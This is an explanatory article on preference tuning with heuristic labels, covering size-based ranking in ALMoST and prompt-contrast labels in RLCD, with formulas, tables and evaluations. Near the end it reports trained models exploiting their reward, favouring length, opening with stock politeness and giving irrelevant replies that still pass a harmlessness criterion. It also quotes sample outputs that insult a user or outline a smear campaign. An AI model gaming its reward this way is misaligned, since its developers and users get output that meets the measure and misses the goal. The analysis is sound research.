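# Preference labels from capability orderings: ranking AI answers by model size, prompt or examples instead of by judgment

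## How a capability ordering takes the place of a judge

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. By then, the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and, usually, to imitate a set of good answers. Developers train it further on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one marked *chosen* and the other *rejected*. These marks are relative, so both answers may be correct or both wrong. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model can still learn from the difference between them.

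Normally a person or a second language model reads the two answers and marks the better one. In a cheaper method, the developer decides in advance which source of answers is more capable and always marks its answer as chosen, so neither a person nor a model has to read them.

### What a label normally costs

An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and picks one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce the scale to a choice between A and B before training. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for research on human feedback, started with 34 crowdworkers, kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time, and paid them a median of $21 an hour. Labelling answers to 10,000 instructions cost $3,000, or about 30 cents an instruction.

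Expert readers cost far more. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 1,530 pairwise choices and gave 1,539 rubric scores. Their time was worth about $48,500 at market rates, or roughly $16 a judgment. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and describes a data-vendor contract of about $500,000 as small.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads answers and scores or compares them. The method became popular in 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a label cost six cents from GPT-4 and 67 cents from a person. By Lambert's figures, an AI label now costs less than a cent, but labeling a large dataset is still expensive. Tülu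 3, an openly documented training recipe, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score answers to 271,000 prompts. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) put the cost at around $10,000 in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*.

LLM judges also have biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five LLM judges and a group of human readers the same 30 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair using markdown formatting (headings, bullets, bold type) and the other plain prose. Four of the five judges picked the formatted answer 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. The sample is small, though the gaps are wide. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased.

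### The label as a rule

A generator is a model together with its prompt and settings. Give every generator $g$ a rank $\rho(g)$ according to its expected ability; the result is a capability ordering. For a prompt $x$, draw an answer $y_i$ from generator $g_i$ and an answer $y_j$ from generator $g_j$. The heuristic label is then

$$
(y_c, y_r) =
\begin{cases}
(y_i, y_j) & \text{if } \rho(g_i) > \rho(g_j)\\
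(y_j, y_i) & \text{if } \rho(g_i) < \rho(g_j)
\end{cases}
$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. A judge's verdict is a function of the prompt and both texts. This rule takes the two ranks and nothing else, so a developer could write down every label before any model had produced a word. Labelling costs nothing beyond generating the answers. The rule is also perfectly consistent, in a way no reader is: it can never put A over B, B over C and C over A.

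An example from Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, shows the mechanics. The prompt asks about the consequences of using a public Wi-Fi network. Three generators answer it. They differ in size, counted in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and in the number of worked examples, or shots, in their prompts. The largest model gets the most shots, which settles the ranking, and three answers give three pairs:

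| Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, five shots | 13 billion, three shots |
| 13 billion, three shots | 7 billion, one shot |
| 30 billion, five shots | 7 billion, one shot |

The middle answer is rejected in one pair and chosen in another. With $K$ ranked generators, each prompt yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so five generators give ten. The table would stay the same even if the smallest model's answer explained the risks clearly and the largest model's answer was off topic. Kim and colleagues, who built a system called ALMoST on such comparisons, concede that their assumptions "are often wrong", because chance affects what a model writes.

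Simpler orderings use size alone. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took a dataset that an LLM judge had labelled, regenerated all its answers, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected. They used two models from the same family, where size reliably predicts benchmark scores. Developers also used this method for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models from 2025, taking the chosen answers from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, which is about one fiftieth the size.

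### Training on the pairs

The obvious use of a good answer is to imitate it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to answer $y$. The SFT loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{c,t} \mid x,\, y_{c,<t})
$$

where $t$ counts through the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the chosen answer. The loss falls as each token becomes more probable given the ones before it. The rejected answer appears nowhere. SFT is therefore the natural comparison case: it shows what the chosen answers are worth by themselves, without the contrast.

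One way to use the contrast is to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The standard recipe borrows the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one item depends only on the difference between two scores. The loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
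$$

averaged over all pairs. When the two scores are equal, $\sigma$ is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the loss drops to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss climbs to 2.13. Confident disagreement with a label is expensive, whether or not the label is right.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to maximise

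$$
\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).
$$

The second term penalizes moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on answers somewhat like those it was trained on.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises the objective above has a known form,

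$$
\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},
$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$, produces the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

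$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_c) - s_\theta(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)
$$

Here $s_\theta(y)$ measures how much more probable the answer $y$ is under the model in training than under the reference model. Each step pushes the chosen answer's probability up relative to the rejected one's, though in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. The push is stronger the more the model's current ordering contradicts the label. All pairs have equal weight at the start, when the model and its reference are identical, and later the pairs that the model orders contrary to their labels have the most. This focuses training on the model's mistakes when the labels are reliable, but when a label is false, the push is strongest if the model already has the two answers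 in the right order.

Neither loss depends on where the labels came from, so a heuristic label can replace a judge's without any change to the training code. The losses also don't require the chosen answer to be good in absolute terms. Geng and colleagues showed this on a public dataset labeled by an LLM judge, after removing every answer from models about as strong as the ones they meant to train. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered the average benchmark score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

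### Where the premise comes from

Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb is that larger models beat smaller ones, more shots beat fewer, and better examples beat worse. As evidence they cite *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that had a different purpose. Askell and colleagues studied how far simple methods, above all prompting, could make a raw language model behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Their prompt consisted of 14 conversations, written by people, in which an assistant behaves well.

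The labelling rule draws on the paper's finding about human preference. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, people somewhat preferred a larger model's answers to a smaller model's, and a model with a longer prompt did better than one with a shorter prompt.

"Somewhat better" is a weak basis for a labelling rule. Suppose people preferred the larger of two models in 60 of 100 comparisons. A rule that always favoured the larger model would contradict the human choice in the other 40. Some of those 40 would reflect differences of taste between annotators, and the ordering should agree with people more often when the models are further apart in ability. The finding, as summarised, also covers only model size and prompt length, so it does not support the third part of the rule, about the quality of the examples.

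Such a finding describes a tendency over many answers, but Kim and colleagues used it to label each individual pair of answers, based on what they call "naive assumptions".

### Three separate claims

The case for heuristic labels conflates three claims, though one can hold without the others. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of an answer, such as how much people like it.

1. **On average, the better generator gives better answers.** The mean of $\mu$ over many prompts is higher for the higher-ranked generator.
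2. **In a given pair, the chosen answer is the better one.** For this prompt and these two texts, $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$.
3. **Training on the pairs produces a model that people prefer.** The comparison is with the model before training, or with one trained on labels from a judge.

A larger model can be better on average without giving the better answer to most prompts. It could lose narrowly on six prompts out of ten and win by a wide margin on the other four. Its average would be higher, but most of the labels preferring its answers would be false. Real cases are less extreme. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), the larger models were better in aggregate, but on reasoning tasks, about a third of the size-based labels that an answer key could check were wrong.

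The third claim is the one a developer cares about. It could be true even if many labels are false, as long as their effects largely cancel out in training. It could also be false even if the first claim is true, and Curci and colleagues report such a case. They trained a small model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, on the original version of their dataset, which had answers from many models and labels from an LLM judge, and its average score over four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. On versions with answers from one larger and one smaller model, labelled by size, the score fell by an average of 0.14 points across several choices of the two models, even though the larger models wrote the better answers. These versions differed from the original both in lacking a judge and in the number of models that wrote the answers. In further runs, the researchers recovered part of the loss by adding more of these models,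 still without a judge. Like much of this research, the study measured benchmark scores, which can rise without people liking the model's answers any better.

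## Ranking by size, examples and prompt quality together: ALMoST

In May 2023, Kim and colleagues turned their rule of thumb into a complete training pipeline. They named the resulting model ALMoST, for Aligned Language Model with Synthetic Training dataset. Open assistants at the time mostly learned by imitating people or OpenAI's models. Dolly-v2 learned from 15,000 examples written by people, Alpaca from 52,000 generated by InstructGPT, and Vicuna from 70,000 conversations that users had with ChatGPT and then shared. Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid both sources. By their count, the only human writing they needed was ten sample queries and eight sample conversations.

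### From queries to ranked answers

A language model received the ten sample queries in a prompt and wrote 10,000 queries of the same kind. Five generators then answered each one. All five used LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had released earlier that year. These models had been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, so their prompts had to show them what an assistant does.

Kim and colleagues used two prompts for this. One, called HHH (for helpful, honest and harmless), borrows its conversations from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The other, called Faithful, has three conversations that Kim and colleagues wrote themselves. They designed it to produce answers that were more faithful to the question, better formatted and longer. The ranking, from best to worst, was:

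1. 30 billion parameters, Faithful prompt, three examples
2. 30 billion, HHH prompt, five examples
3. 13 billion, HHH prompt, three examples
4. 7 billion, HHH prompt, three examples
5. 7 billion, HHH prompt, one example

These answers can form ten pairs. The first generator's answer is chosen in every pair that includes it, and the fifth generator's is always rejected.

The three parts of the rule of thumb conflict at the top of this list. The first two generators are the same size, but the first has the better prompt and the second has more examples. Ranking them by number of examples would reverse their order, but Kim and colleagues gave priority to the prompt.

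The three rules provide only a partial order. They rank two generators only when one is at least as good as the other in size, number of examples and prompt quality. In every other case, someone has to decide which of the three matters most. In the code that Kim and colleagues released, the user makes this decision by typing in the whole ranking by hand. The instructions include a sample ranking of three Llama 2 generators and remark that it "might be right order".

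### The length rule and the Stack Exchange check

Some of these labels were bound to be false, for instance when a large model stopped after a few words. Kim and colleagues found that such labels made reward-model training unstable, so they filtered the pairs first.

Their "heuristic filter" looks at wording and length. It throws out answers with certain stock phrases, "I don't know" among them. It then applies a length rule to the pairs. Let $\ell(y)$ be the length of an answer in characters, and let $M$ and $S$ be the mean and the standard deviation of the lengths of all the answers to that query. A pair survives if

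$$
\ell(y_c) > \ell(y_r) \quad \text{or} \quad \ell(y_c) > M - \tfrac{S}{2}.
$$

So the chosen answer must be longer than the rejected one or at most half a standard deviation below the average length.

Suppose the five answers to a query, in rank order, have 400, 150, 350, 450 and 250 characters. The mean is 320 and the standard deviation about 108, which puts the cutoff at about 266. The second-ranked answer, with 150 characters, is below the cutoff and shorter than the three answers ranked beneath it, so the three pairs that mark it as chosen are removed. The top answer is shorter than the fourth-ranked one, but that pair stays because the top answer's 400 characters are above the cutoff. Seven of the ten pairs remain.

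Kim and colleagues had noticed that better answers were usually longer and that very short ones were often failed generations. They also saw that if they kept only pairs with a longer chosen answer, the reward model could learn to score only length. The cutoff is a compromise that allows the chosen answer to be shorter, as long as it isn't suspiciously short.

The compromise is one-sided, though, because the length rule deletes only pairs whose chosen answer is no longer than the rejected one. It never deletes a pair because the chosen answer is far too long or the rejected one is a fragment, so the share of pairs with a longer chosen answer can't fall. Kim and colleagues say that the filter keeps the reward model from length bias, but by construction it makes length a better predictor of the label.

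The filtering also brings human judgment back in. The ordering needs no reader, but somebody had to look at the outputs to learn that short answers were usually failures, that certain phrases marked bad ones, and that half a standard deviation was a sensible margin. Kim and colleagues judged the pairs in bulk, by writing down what a bad answer looks like and deleting the pairs in which the ordering had favoured one. Whether a pair enters the dataset now depends on the text of the answers, though the label still depends only on the ranks. *Olmo 3* (2025) still had to deal with length bias in pairs labelled by size, and it also used a length filter.

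The remaining pairs then had to pass a check by a reward model trained on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users vote on answers. Kim and colleagues kept a pair only when this model also gave the chosen answer the higher score. This step is a form of judgment, because the model scores the text of both answers and was trained to do so from human votes. The votes were free and cast for other purposes, but the training set for such a model contained 25,057 pairs, so "18 pieces of human writing" understates how much human input went into the labels.

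After filtering, 13,687 comparisons were left. Kim and colleagues don't report how many the filters removed. Ten thousand queries with ten pairs each would make 100,000 candidates, so if they started from every possible pair, the filters removed about six out of seven. In that case, the ordering would have mainly supplied candidate labels, and the filters would have determined which ones were kept.

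### Testing the three assumptions

Kim and colleagues also tested whether size, number of examples and prompt quality really improve the answers. They took a set of 80 varied prompts, known as the Vicuna questions, and compared eight generators with Alpaca-7B, the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. GPT-4 was the judge. Because it tended to favour whichever answer came first, it saw each pair twice, once in each order, which gives 160 judgments per generator. Kim and colleagues report these results against Alpaca-7B:

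| Generator | Wins | Ties | Losses | Rank in ALMoST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, HHH, one example | 12 | 15 | 133 | 5 |
| 7 billion, HHH, three examples | 12 | 14 | 134 | 4 |
| 7 billion, HHH, five examples | 15 | 17 | 128 | not used |
| 13 billion, HHH, three examples | 17 | 17 | 126 | 3 |
| 30 billion, HHH, five examples | 39 | 21 | 100 | 2 |
| 7 billion, Faithful, three examples | 52 | 14 | 94 | not used |
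| 13 billion, Faithful, three examples | 59 | 19 | 82 | not used |
| 30 billion, Faithful, three examples | 77 | 13 | 70 | 1 |

The number of examples made almost no difference. Going from one example to three added no wins, and going to five added three. A gap of three wins out of 160 could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that more examples help a little, but their results hardly support even that. The dataset still ranked the 7-billion-parameter model with three examples above the same model with one, and the labels on those pairs were as firm as any others.

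*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports similar results from human comparisons. Contractors chatted with models that had either the full 14-conversation prompt or a prompt with a single conversation. They preferred the model with the full prompt 56% of the time at 13 billion parameters and 53% at 52 billion. Always labeling the answer from the longer prompt as better would have contradicted their choices in nearly half the comparisons.

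The evidence for ranking by size is stronger. With the Faithful prompt and three examples held fixed, wins rose from 52 to 59 to 77 as the model grew. With the HHH prompt and three examples, they rose only from 12 to 17 between 7 and 13 billion parameters. They reached 39 at 30 billion, but that generator also had two more examples in its prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The contractors of 2021 preferred a model with 52 billion parameters to one with 200 million 84% of the time, but to one with 13 billion only 55% of the time.

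The prompt mattered most. Replacing HHH with Faithful took the 7-billion model from 12 wins to 52, and the 13-billion model from 17 to 59. With the Faithful prompt, the 7-billion model did better against Alpaca than the 30-billion model with HHH, which had more than four times the parameters and two more examples. If both had been in the same dataset and ranked by size first, most of the labels between them would probably have been wrong. ALMoST avoided this problem because, among the five generators that made its dataset, only the largest model had the Faithful prompt.

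The order of the small and large models is only inferred, because each was compared with Alpaca and not with the other. A more serious weakness is that the test did not hold answer length constant, even though Kim and colleagues had written the Faithful prompt to draw out longer answers. Some of the 40 extra wins may therefore reflect GPT-4's tendency to favor longer answers, and the table doesn't show how many. "Better demonstrations beat worse ones" also requires the most judgment of the three rules. A developer can look up a parameter count and count examples, but someone has to read two prompts to say which is better.

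### The reward model against human choices

Kim and colleagues tested whether the reward model trained on the filtered pairs could predict human preferences. They used the "helpful-base" part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between answers, which Anthropic published in 2022. The reward model scores both answers in a pair and is correct when it gives the higher score to the answer the person chose.

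| What decides | Training pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | none | 50.0% |
| ALMoST pairs without the heuristic filter | not given | 55.5% |
| Always the longer answer | none | 59.4% |
| ALMoST pairs without the Stack Exchange check | not given | 63.3% |
| Stack Exchange votes alone | 25,057 | 63.7% |
| ALMoST pairs with both filters | 13,687 | 65.2% |
| Human choices, single-turn conversations only | 11,738 | 65.2% |
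| Human choices, full training set | 43,835 | 71.8% |

Kim and colleagues stress that their reward model reached 90% of the accuracy of one trained on all the human data (65.2% against 71.8%, a ratio of about 91%), but random guessing, at 50%, would reach about 70% by the same measure. The model trained on synthetic pairs beat chance by 15.2 points, about 70% of the human-data model's 21.8-point gain. It beat the rule of always picking the longer answer by 5.8 points, a little under half of the human-data model's 12.4-point gain.

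ALMoST's synthetic data led to exactly the same accuracy as the smaller human dataset, which had about the same number of pairs, also from single-turn conversations (one query, one answer). So on this test, a filtered synthetic pair was roughly as useful as a human one. The full human set led by 6.6 points, but it was more than three times as large and, like the test, included longer conversations, so its lead doesn't come only from better labels.

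The run without the heuristic filter is the strongest evidence against the idea that an ordering is enough. The reward model trained on that version agreed with people 55.5% of the time, less often than a rule that counts characters, which scored 59.4%. The filter raised agreement by nearly ten points, to 65.2%, which is more than the finished model's margin over the length rule. Kim and colleagues read the final score as a sign that their model had avoided length bias, since a model that only measured length would have scored lower. The score shows that the model had learned something besides length, but it could still have been giving length far too much weight, and an average over the whole test set can't rule this out. A better test would use pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer.

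Removing the Stack Exchange check lowered the score by only 1.9 points. Stack Exchange votes alone reached 63.7%, slightly more than the ordering with only the heuristic filter. These gaps are small enough for chance to matter. Helpful-base is only part of the 8,552-pair HH-RLHF test set, so each percentage has a standard error of more than half a point. The two sources seem about equally good, and combining them probably helped a little.

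Scores near 100% are unrealistic on this dataset. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) deliberately flipped some of the labels in several preference datasets and measured how quickly reward models lost confidence. Their confidence fell towards 50% sooner on HH-RLHF than on most of the others, which suggests that many of its labels were already noisy. HH-RLHF also has more pairs of very similar answers, which are hard to rank.

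In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), a later audit, Qwen3.5-9B reached 68.5% on the full HH-RLHF test set after DPO training on the dataset's human labels. Qwen3.5-9B is a far stronger model than any LLaMA of 2023. The audit checked 450 suspicious test pairs and confirmed 191 label errors, but removing them raised the score only to 69.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' because the full test set also covers harmlessness. Still, they suggest that 65.2% is closer to the practical ceiling than a comparison with a perfect score would imply, and that much of the remaining disagreement comes from close calls, with label errors accounting for less of it.

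### From the reward model to an assistant

A reward model can't answer questions, so Kim and colleagues used theirs in two further stages. The first, reward-model-guided self-play, produces example conversations. One LLaMA model plays the user and another, with the Faithful prompt, plays the assistant. At each turn, the assistant model writes four candidate answers, and the one with the highest reward score goes into the conversation. They then use SFT to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to imitate the finished conversations.

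This stage allows a fairly clean measurement of what the reward model added. Kim and colleagues trained one model on conversations made with the best-of-four selection and another on conversations made without it, and GPT-4 compared each with Alpaca-7B. The win rate was 54.3% with selection and 40.0% without. When they also replaced the Faithful prompt with HHH, the rate without selection fell to 15.0%. The reward model added about 14 points and the choice of prompt added 25. On these figures, the three handwritten conversations in the Faithful prompt contributed more to the assistant than the ranked generators, filters and reward model combined.

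In the last stage, the imitating model was trained further with reinforcement learning, using scores from the reward model. The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that improves a model in small steps.

Kim and colleagues then asked people to compare the final model with others on the Vicuna questions. Raters saw two answers to the same question and picked the one that was more helpful, harmless and honest, or called it a tie. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

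The final model won 47 of 80 comparisons with Dolly-v2 (58.8%) and 44 of 80 with Alpaca (55.0%). The Alpaca result is more informative because Alpaca started from the same LLaMA models as ALMoST but learned from the outputs of a commercial system, while Dolly-v2 was built on Pythia, a different family. The 55% win rate has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the human evaluation supports rough parity with Alpaca, and perhaps a modest lead.

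Against Vicuna, the final ALMoST model won 25% of the questions, tied on 25% and lost the other 50%. Kim and colleagues call this competitive but add that there was still much room for improvement.

Comparing the final model with its own starting point is the most direct test of the reinforcement learning stage. Raters preferred the final model on 30 questions (37.5%), called 29 a tie (36.3%), and preferred the earlier version on 21 (about 26%). A 30 to 21 split could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 also favoured the final model. It declared fewer ties than the human raters and rated Vicuna more favourably than they did.

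None of these comparisons changes only the labels. ALMoST differs from Alpaca in its queries, prompts, example conversations, training method and the source of its preferences. No version of ALMoST was trained on the same answers with labels from people or GPT-4. The human evaluation shows that a pipeline with heuristic labels could produce an assistant about as good as some of its rivals in 2023, but it can't show how much the labels contributed.

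Reinforcement learning also lowered the model's scores on honesty, as measured by a set of hand-written comparisons, and on two general benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Researchers call this an alignment tax, meaning that a model gets worse at other things as it gets better at behaving like an assistant. Kim and colleagues mention earlier evidence that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters are especially prone to it, and theirs had 7 billion. Later work suggests that training on heuristic labels doesn't have to cause such losses. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs labelled by size alone, and it matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks that included MMLU.

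## Ranking one model's answers by the prompt that produced them

In ALMoST, the wording of the prompt made more difference than the size of the model, so an ordering can leave size out. One model answers the same request twice, once under a prompt that asks for a good answer and once under a prompt that asks for a bad one, and the answer from the first prompt gets the chosen label. *RLCD* (Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation; Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) built a training method on this idea.

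### Building a pair

Each request is a conversation in which the assistant speaks next. Yang and colleagues insert a short description in parentheses just before the model starts writing. For helpfulness, the description is "giving a helpful response" in the positive prompt and "giving an unhelpful response" in the negative prompt. They train a reward model on the resulting pairs of answers and use it for reinforcement learning with PPO, as Kim and colleagues did.

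They give two rules for writing the prompts:

1. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired trait, and the difference should be as large as possible.
2. In every other respect, the two prompts should look as similar as possible.

The second rule is needed because any other difference between the prompts can also affect the answers. If only the positive prompt mentioned politeness, the chosen answers would be more polite as well as more helpful, and the reward model could learn to reward either quality. ALMoST's two prompts broke this rule because they contained different conversations. Yang and colleagues found that models respond strongly even to small hints, so they suggest that the second rule often deserves more attention than the first.

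One of their harmlessness examples shows what contrasting prompts add. A user asks how to ruin someone's reputation, the assistant suggests forging a document, and the user then wants to accuse the person of being a paedophile. When LLaMA-7B answered twice under the same neutral prompt, one answer suggested a tweet and the other a vaguer insult. Both helped with the smear, but the same model, used as a judge, gave the second a 57.7% chance of being better. Under the positive prompt, the model's answer called the accusation "a bad idea for multiple reasons" and warned of the consequences for the victim. Under the negative prompt, its answer told the user to go ahead. The label based on the prompts is clearly right here, whereas the judge had to compare two answers that were almost equally bad.

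The prompts also relabel the assistant's earlier replies. The positive prompt gives them the negative description, so the forgery advice serves as an example of what the next reply should differ from. The negative prompt does the reverse.

### Results against judge labels and imitation

Yang and colleagues tested three tasks, each with about 40,000 starting prompts: harmless replies to offensive or unethical conversations, helpful replies to requests for information or advice, and outlines for stories. They wrote 16 pairs of descriptions for harmlessness, three for outlines and one for helpfulness. LLaMA models with 7 or 30 billion parameters generated the training answers, but the model trained on them always had 7 billion.

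They compared RLCD with two alternatives. In the first, the model wrote two answers under one neutral prompt and then judged them. The second, context distillation, was SFT on the answers from the positive prompt alone. People rated 200 pairs of outputs per comparison on a scale where the two scores add to nine, so 4.5 means a tie. GPT-4 picked a winner in 1,000 pairs. The table gives RLCD's score, or its share of wins, against each alternative.

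| Task and size of the data-writing model | Against judge labels: people | Against judge labels: GPT-4 | Against context distillation: people | Against context distillation: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7 billion | 5.62 | 84.8% | 4.51 | 69.7% |
| Helpfulness, 7 billion | 5.88 | 85.4% | 5.73 | 89.5% |
| Outlines, 7 billion | 5.97 | 78.5% | 5.67 | 71.8% |
| Harmlessness, 30 billion | 4.71 | 60.3% | 4.80 | 64.5% |
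| Helpfulness, 30 billion | 4.51 | 47.8% | 5.72 | 74.9% |
| Outlines, 30 billion | 4.76 | 35.9% | 5.78 | 62.2% |

With the small data-writing model, RLCD easily beat judge labels. With the larger one, the human raters saw little difference between the two methods, and GPT-4 clearly preferred the outlines from the judge-labelled method. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on those outlines only 59% of the time. RLCD kept more of its lead over context distillation, which suggests that the rejected answers helped.

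In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the answers from the two prompts but had the model that wrote them relabel each pair. When that model had 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original prompt labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the task. With 30 billion parameters, GPT-4 still narrowly preferred the model trained on prompt labels for harmless conversations, but chose it in only 47.3% of comparisons for helpfulness and 36.4% for outlines. So the small model was much better at writing a good and a bad answer on request than at telling them apart afterwards, and the larger one had mostly closed that gap. The judge that relabeled the pairs was a raw LLaMA model without worked examples, so these results are only weak evidence of how prompt labels would compare with those of a strong modern judge.

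### Why a contrast can beat a judge

Yang and colleagues argue that two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so the judge's errors can outweigh the real difference between them. Using two opposed prompts makes the answers differ more, which leaves fewer close cases. The labels are more accurate as a result, but the training data has fewer difficult examples.

They support this with a simplified model. Suppose that the quality of an answer varies around a mean set by its prompt, with a standard deviation of one, and that the judge misreads each answer's quality by a random error of the same size. For two answers to one prompt, the judge is right 75% of the time. If the means under the two prompts differ by $\Delta$, the prompt label is right with probability

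$$
\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 50% when the prompts make no difference and about 98% when $\Delta = 3$. The prompt label can even do better on close pairs. When the two qualities differ by at most 0.2, the judge is right 52.8% of the time and the prompt label 57.4%, again with $\Delta = 3$. The judge sees only two similar answers, whereas the label also draws on knowing which prompt produced each.

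In practice, the gap was probably far below three. Yang and colleagues checked the labels against a separate reward model trained on human choices. The prompt labels matched its preferences on 54% of harmlessness pairs and 68% of helpfulness pairs from the 7-billion-parameter model, and on 60% and 74% from the 30-billion-parameter model. The judge's labels did worse, matching on 44% to 66%. In the simplified model, the rates for the prompt labels correspond to gaps of about 0.1 to 0.9, at which the label on a close pair is right at most about 52% of the time. The separate reward model also makes mistakes, so the true gaps may be larger. Still, the prompt labels' advantage probably came from having fewer close pairs rather than from labelling the close ones well.

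The positive prompt alone didn't explain the results. When Yang and colleagues used it for both answers and let the judge choose between them, RLCD beat this version about as often as it had beaten the one with the neutral prompt.

### What each ordering holds fixed

Both answers in an RLCD pair come from the same model, so they draw on the same vocabulary and stored knowledge, and the developer names the trait that is supposed to separate them. A label based on model size doesn't specify a trait, so it rewards every way the larger model's answers differ. That model may know more, reason better, write at greater length, use more headings, sound more certain or refuse different requests.

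In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured how much the answers in such pairs differ. They started with 32,000 prompts and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to them. For one dataset, the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer to each prompt, which became the chosen answer. For another, GPT-4 Turbo revised Llama's answer, changing as little as it could. Both datasets use heuristic labels, because the stronger model's text is always the chosen answer.

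| How the pair was made | Shared vocabulary | Characters to change |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model writes a new answer | 24% | 1,607 |
| One model answers twice | 39% | 1,258 |
| Stronger model revises the answer | 43% | 1,108 |

The first column gives the words (or pieces of words) that appear in both answers as a share of those that appear in either. The second gives the number of single-character edits needed to turn one answer into the other. Two models from different families probably differ more than a large and a small model from one family, and opposed prompts should push one model's answers further apart than the middle row shows. Still, changing the model changes much of the text. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report that training on high-quality answers can make a model worse when the pairs differ in many uncontrolled ways.

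Holding knowledge fixed is also a limitation, because a prompt can't supply a fact that the model never learned. In one RLCD pair, a user asks whether to thaw a turkey before deep-frying it. The positive prompt yields "You should" and the negative one "Umm... no." The label is right, but only because the model had already learned the answer and the negative prompt led it to output the opposite. Pairs from two model sizes, by contrast, can contain facts and methods that the smaller model lacks. Prompt contrasts therefore work better for traits that the model can already show on request, such as declining to help with a smear, than for new knowledge.

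### Where the contrast fails

Yang and colleagues published a random selection of their pairs, so the failures among them are probably typical. Sometimes the model doesn't follow the prompts. When asked for more kinds of chips for nachos, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "What is your purpose?" under the helpful prompt and suggested nacho chips under the unhelpful one. The reward model is still trained to prefer the first answer, because the label depends only on the prompt.

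In other pairs the label is right, but both answers are exaggerated. For the reputation request, the 30-billion model's positive answer told the user to "stop being a horrible human being" and accused the user of being the paedophile. Its negative answer laid out a smear campaign with planted news stories. The refusal is the better answer, but training on this pair also rewards the insults.

A model can learn tone as a shortcut even when the prompts differ by only a few words. In early trials, RLCD's models learned to begin most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so Yang and colleagues removed many mentions of politeness from the prompts. When they made the prompts purely about harmlessness, the trained model often gave replies unrelated to the conversation. An irrelevant reply is rarely harmful, so it still met the harmlessness criterion.

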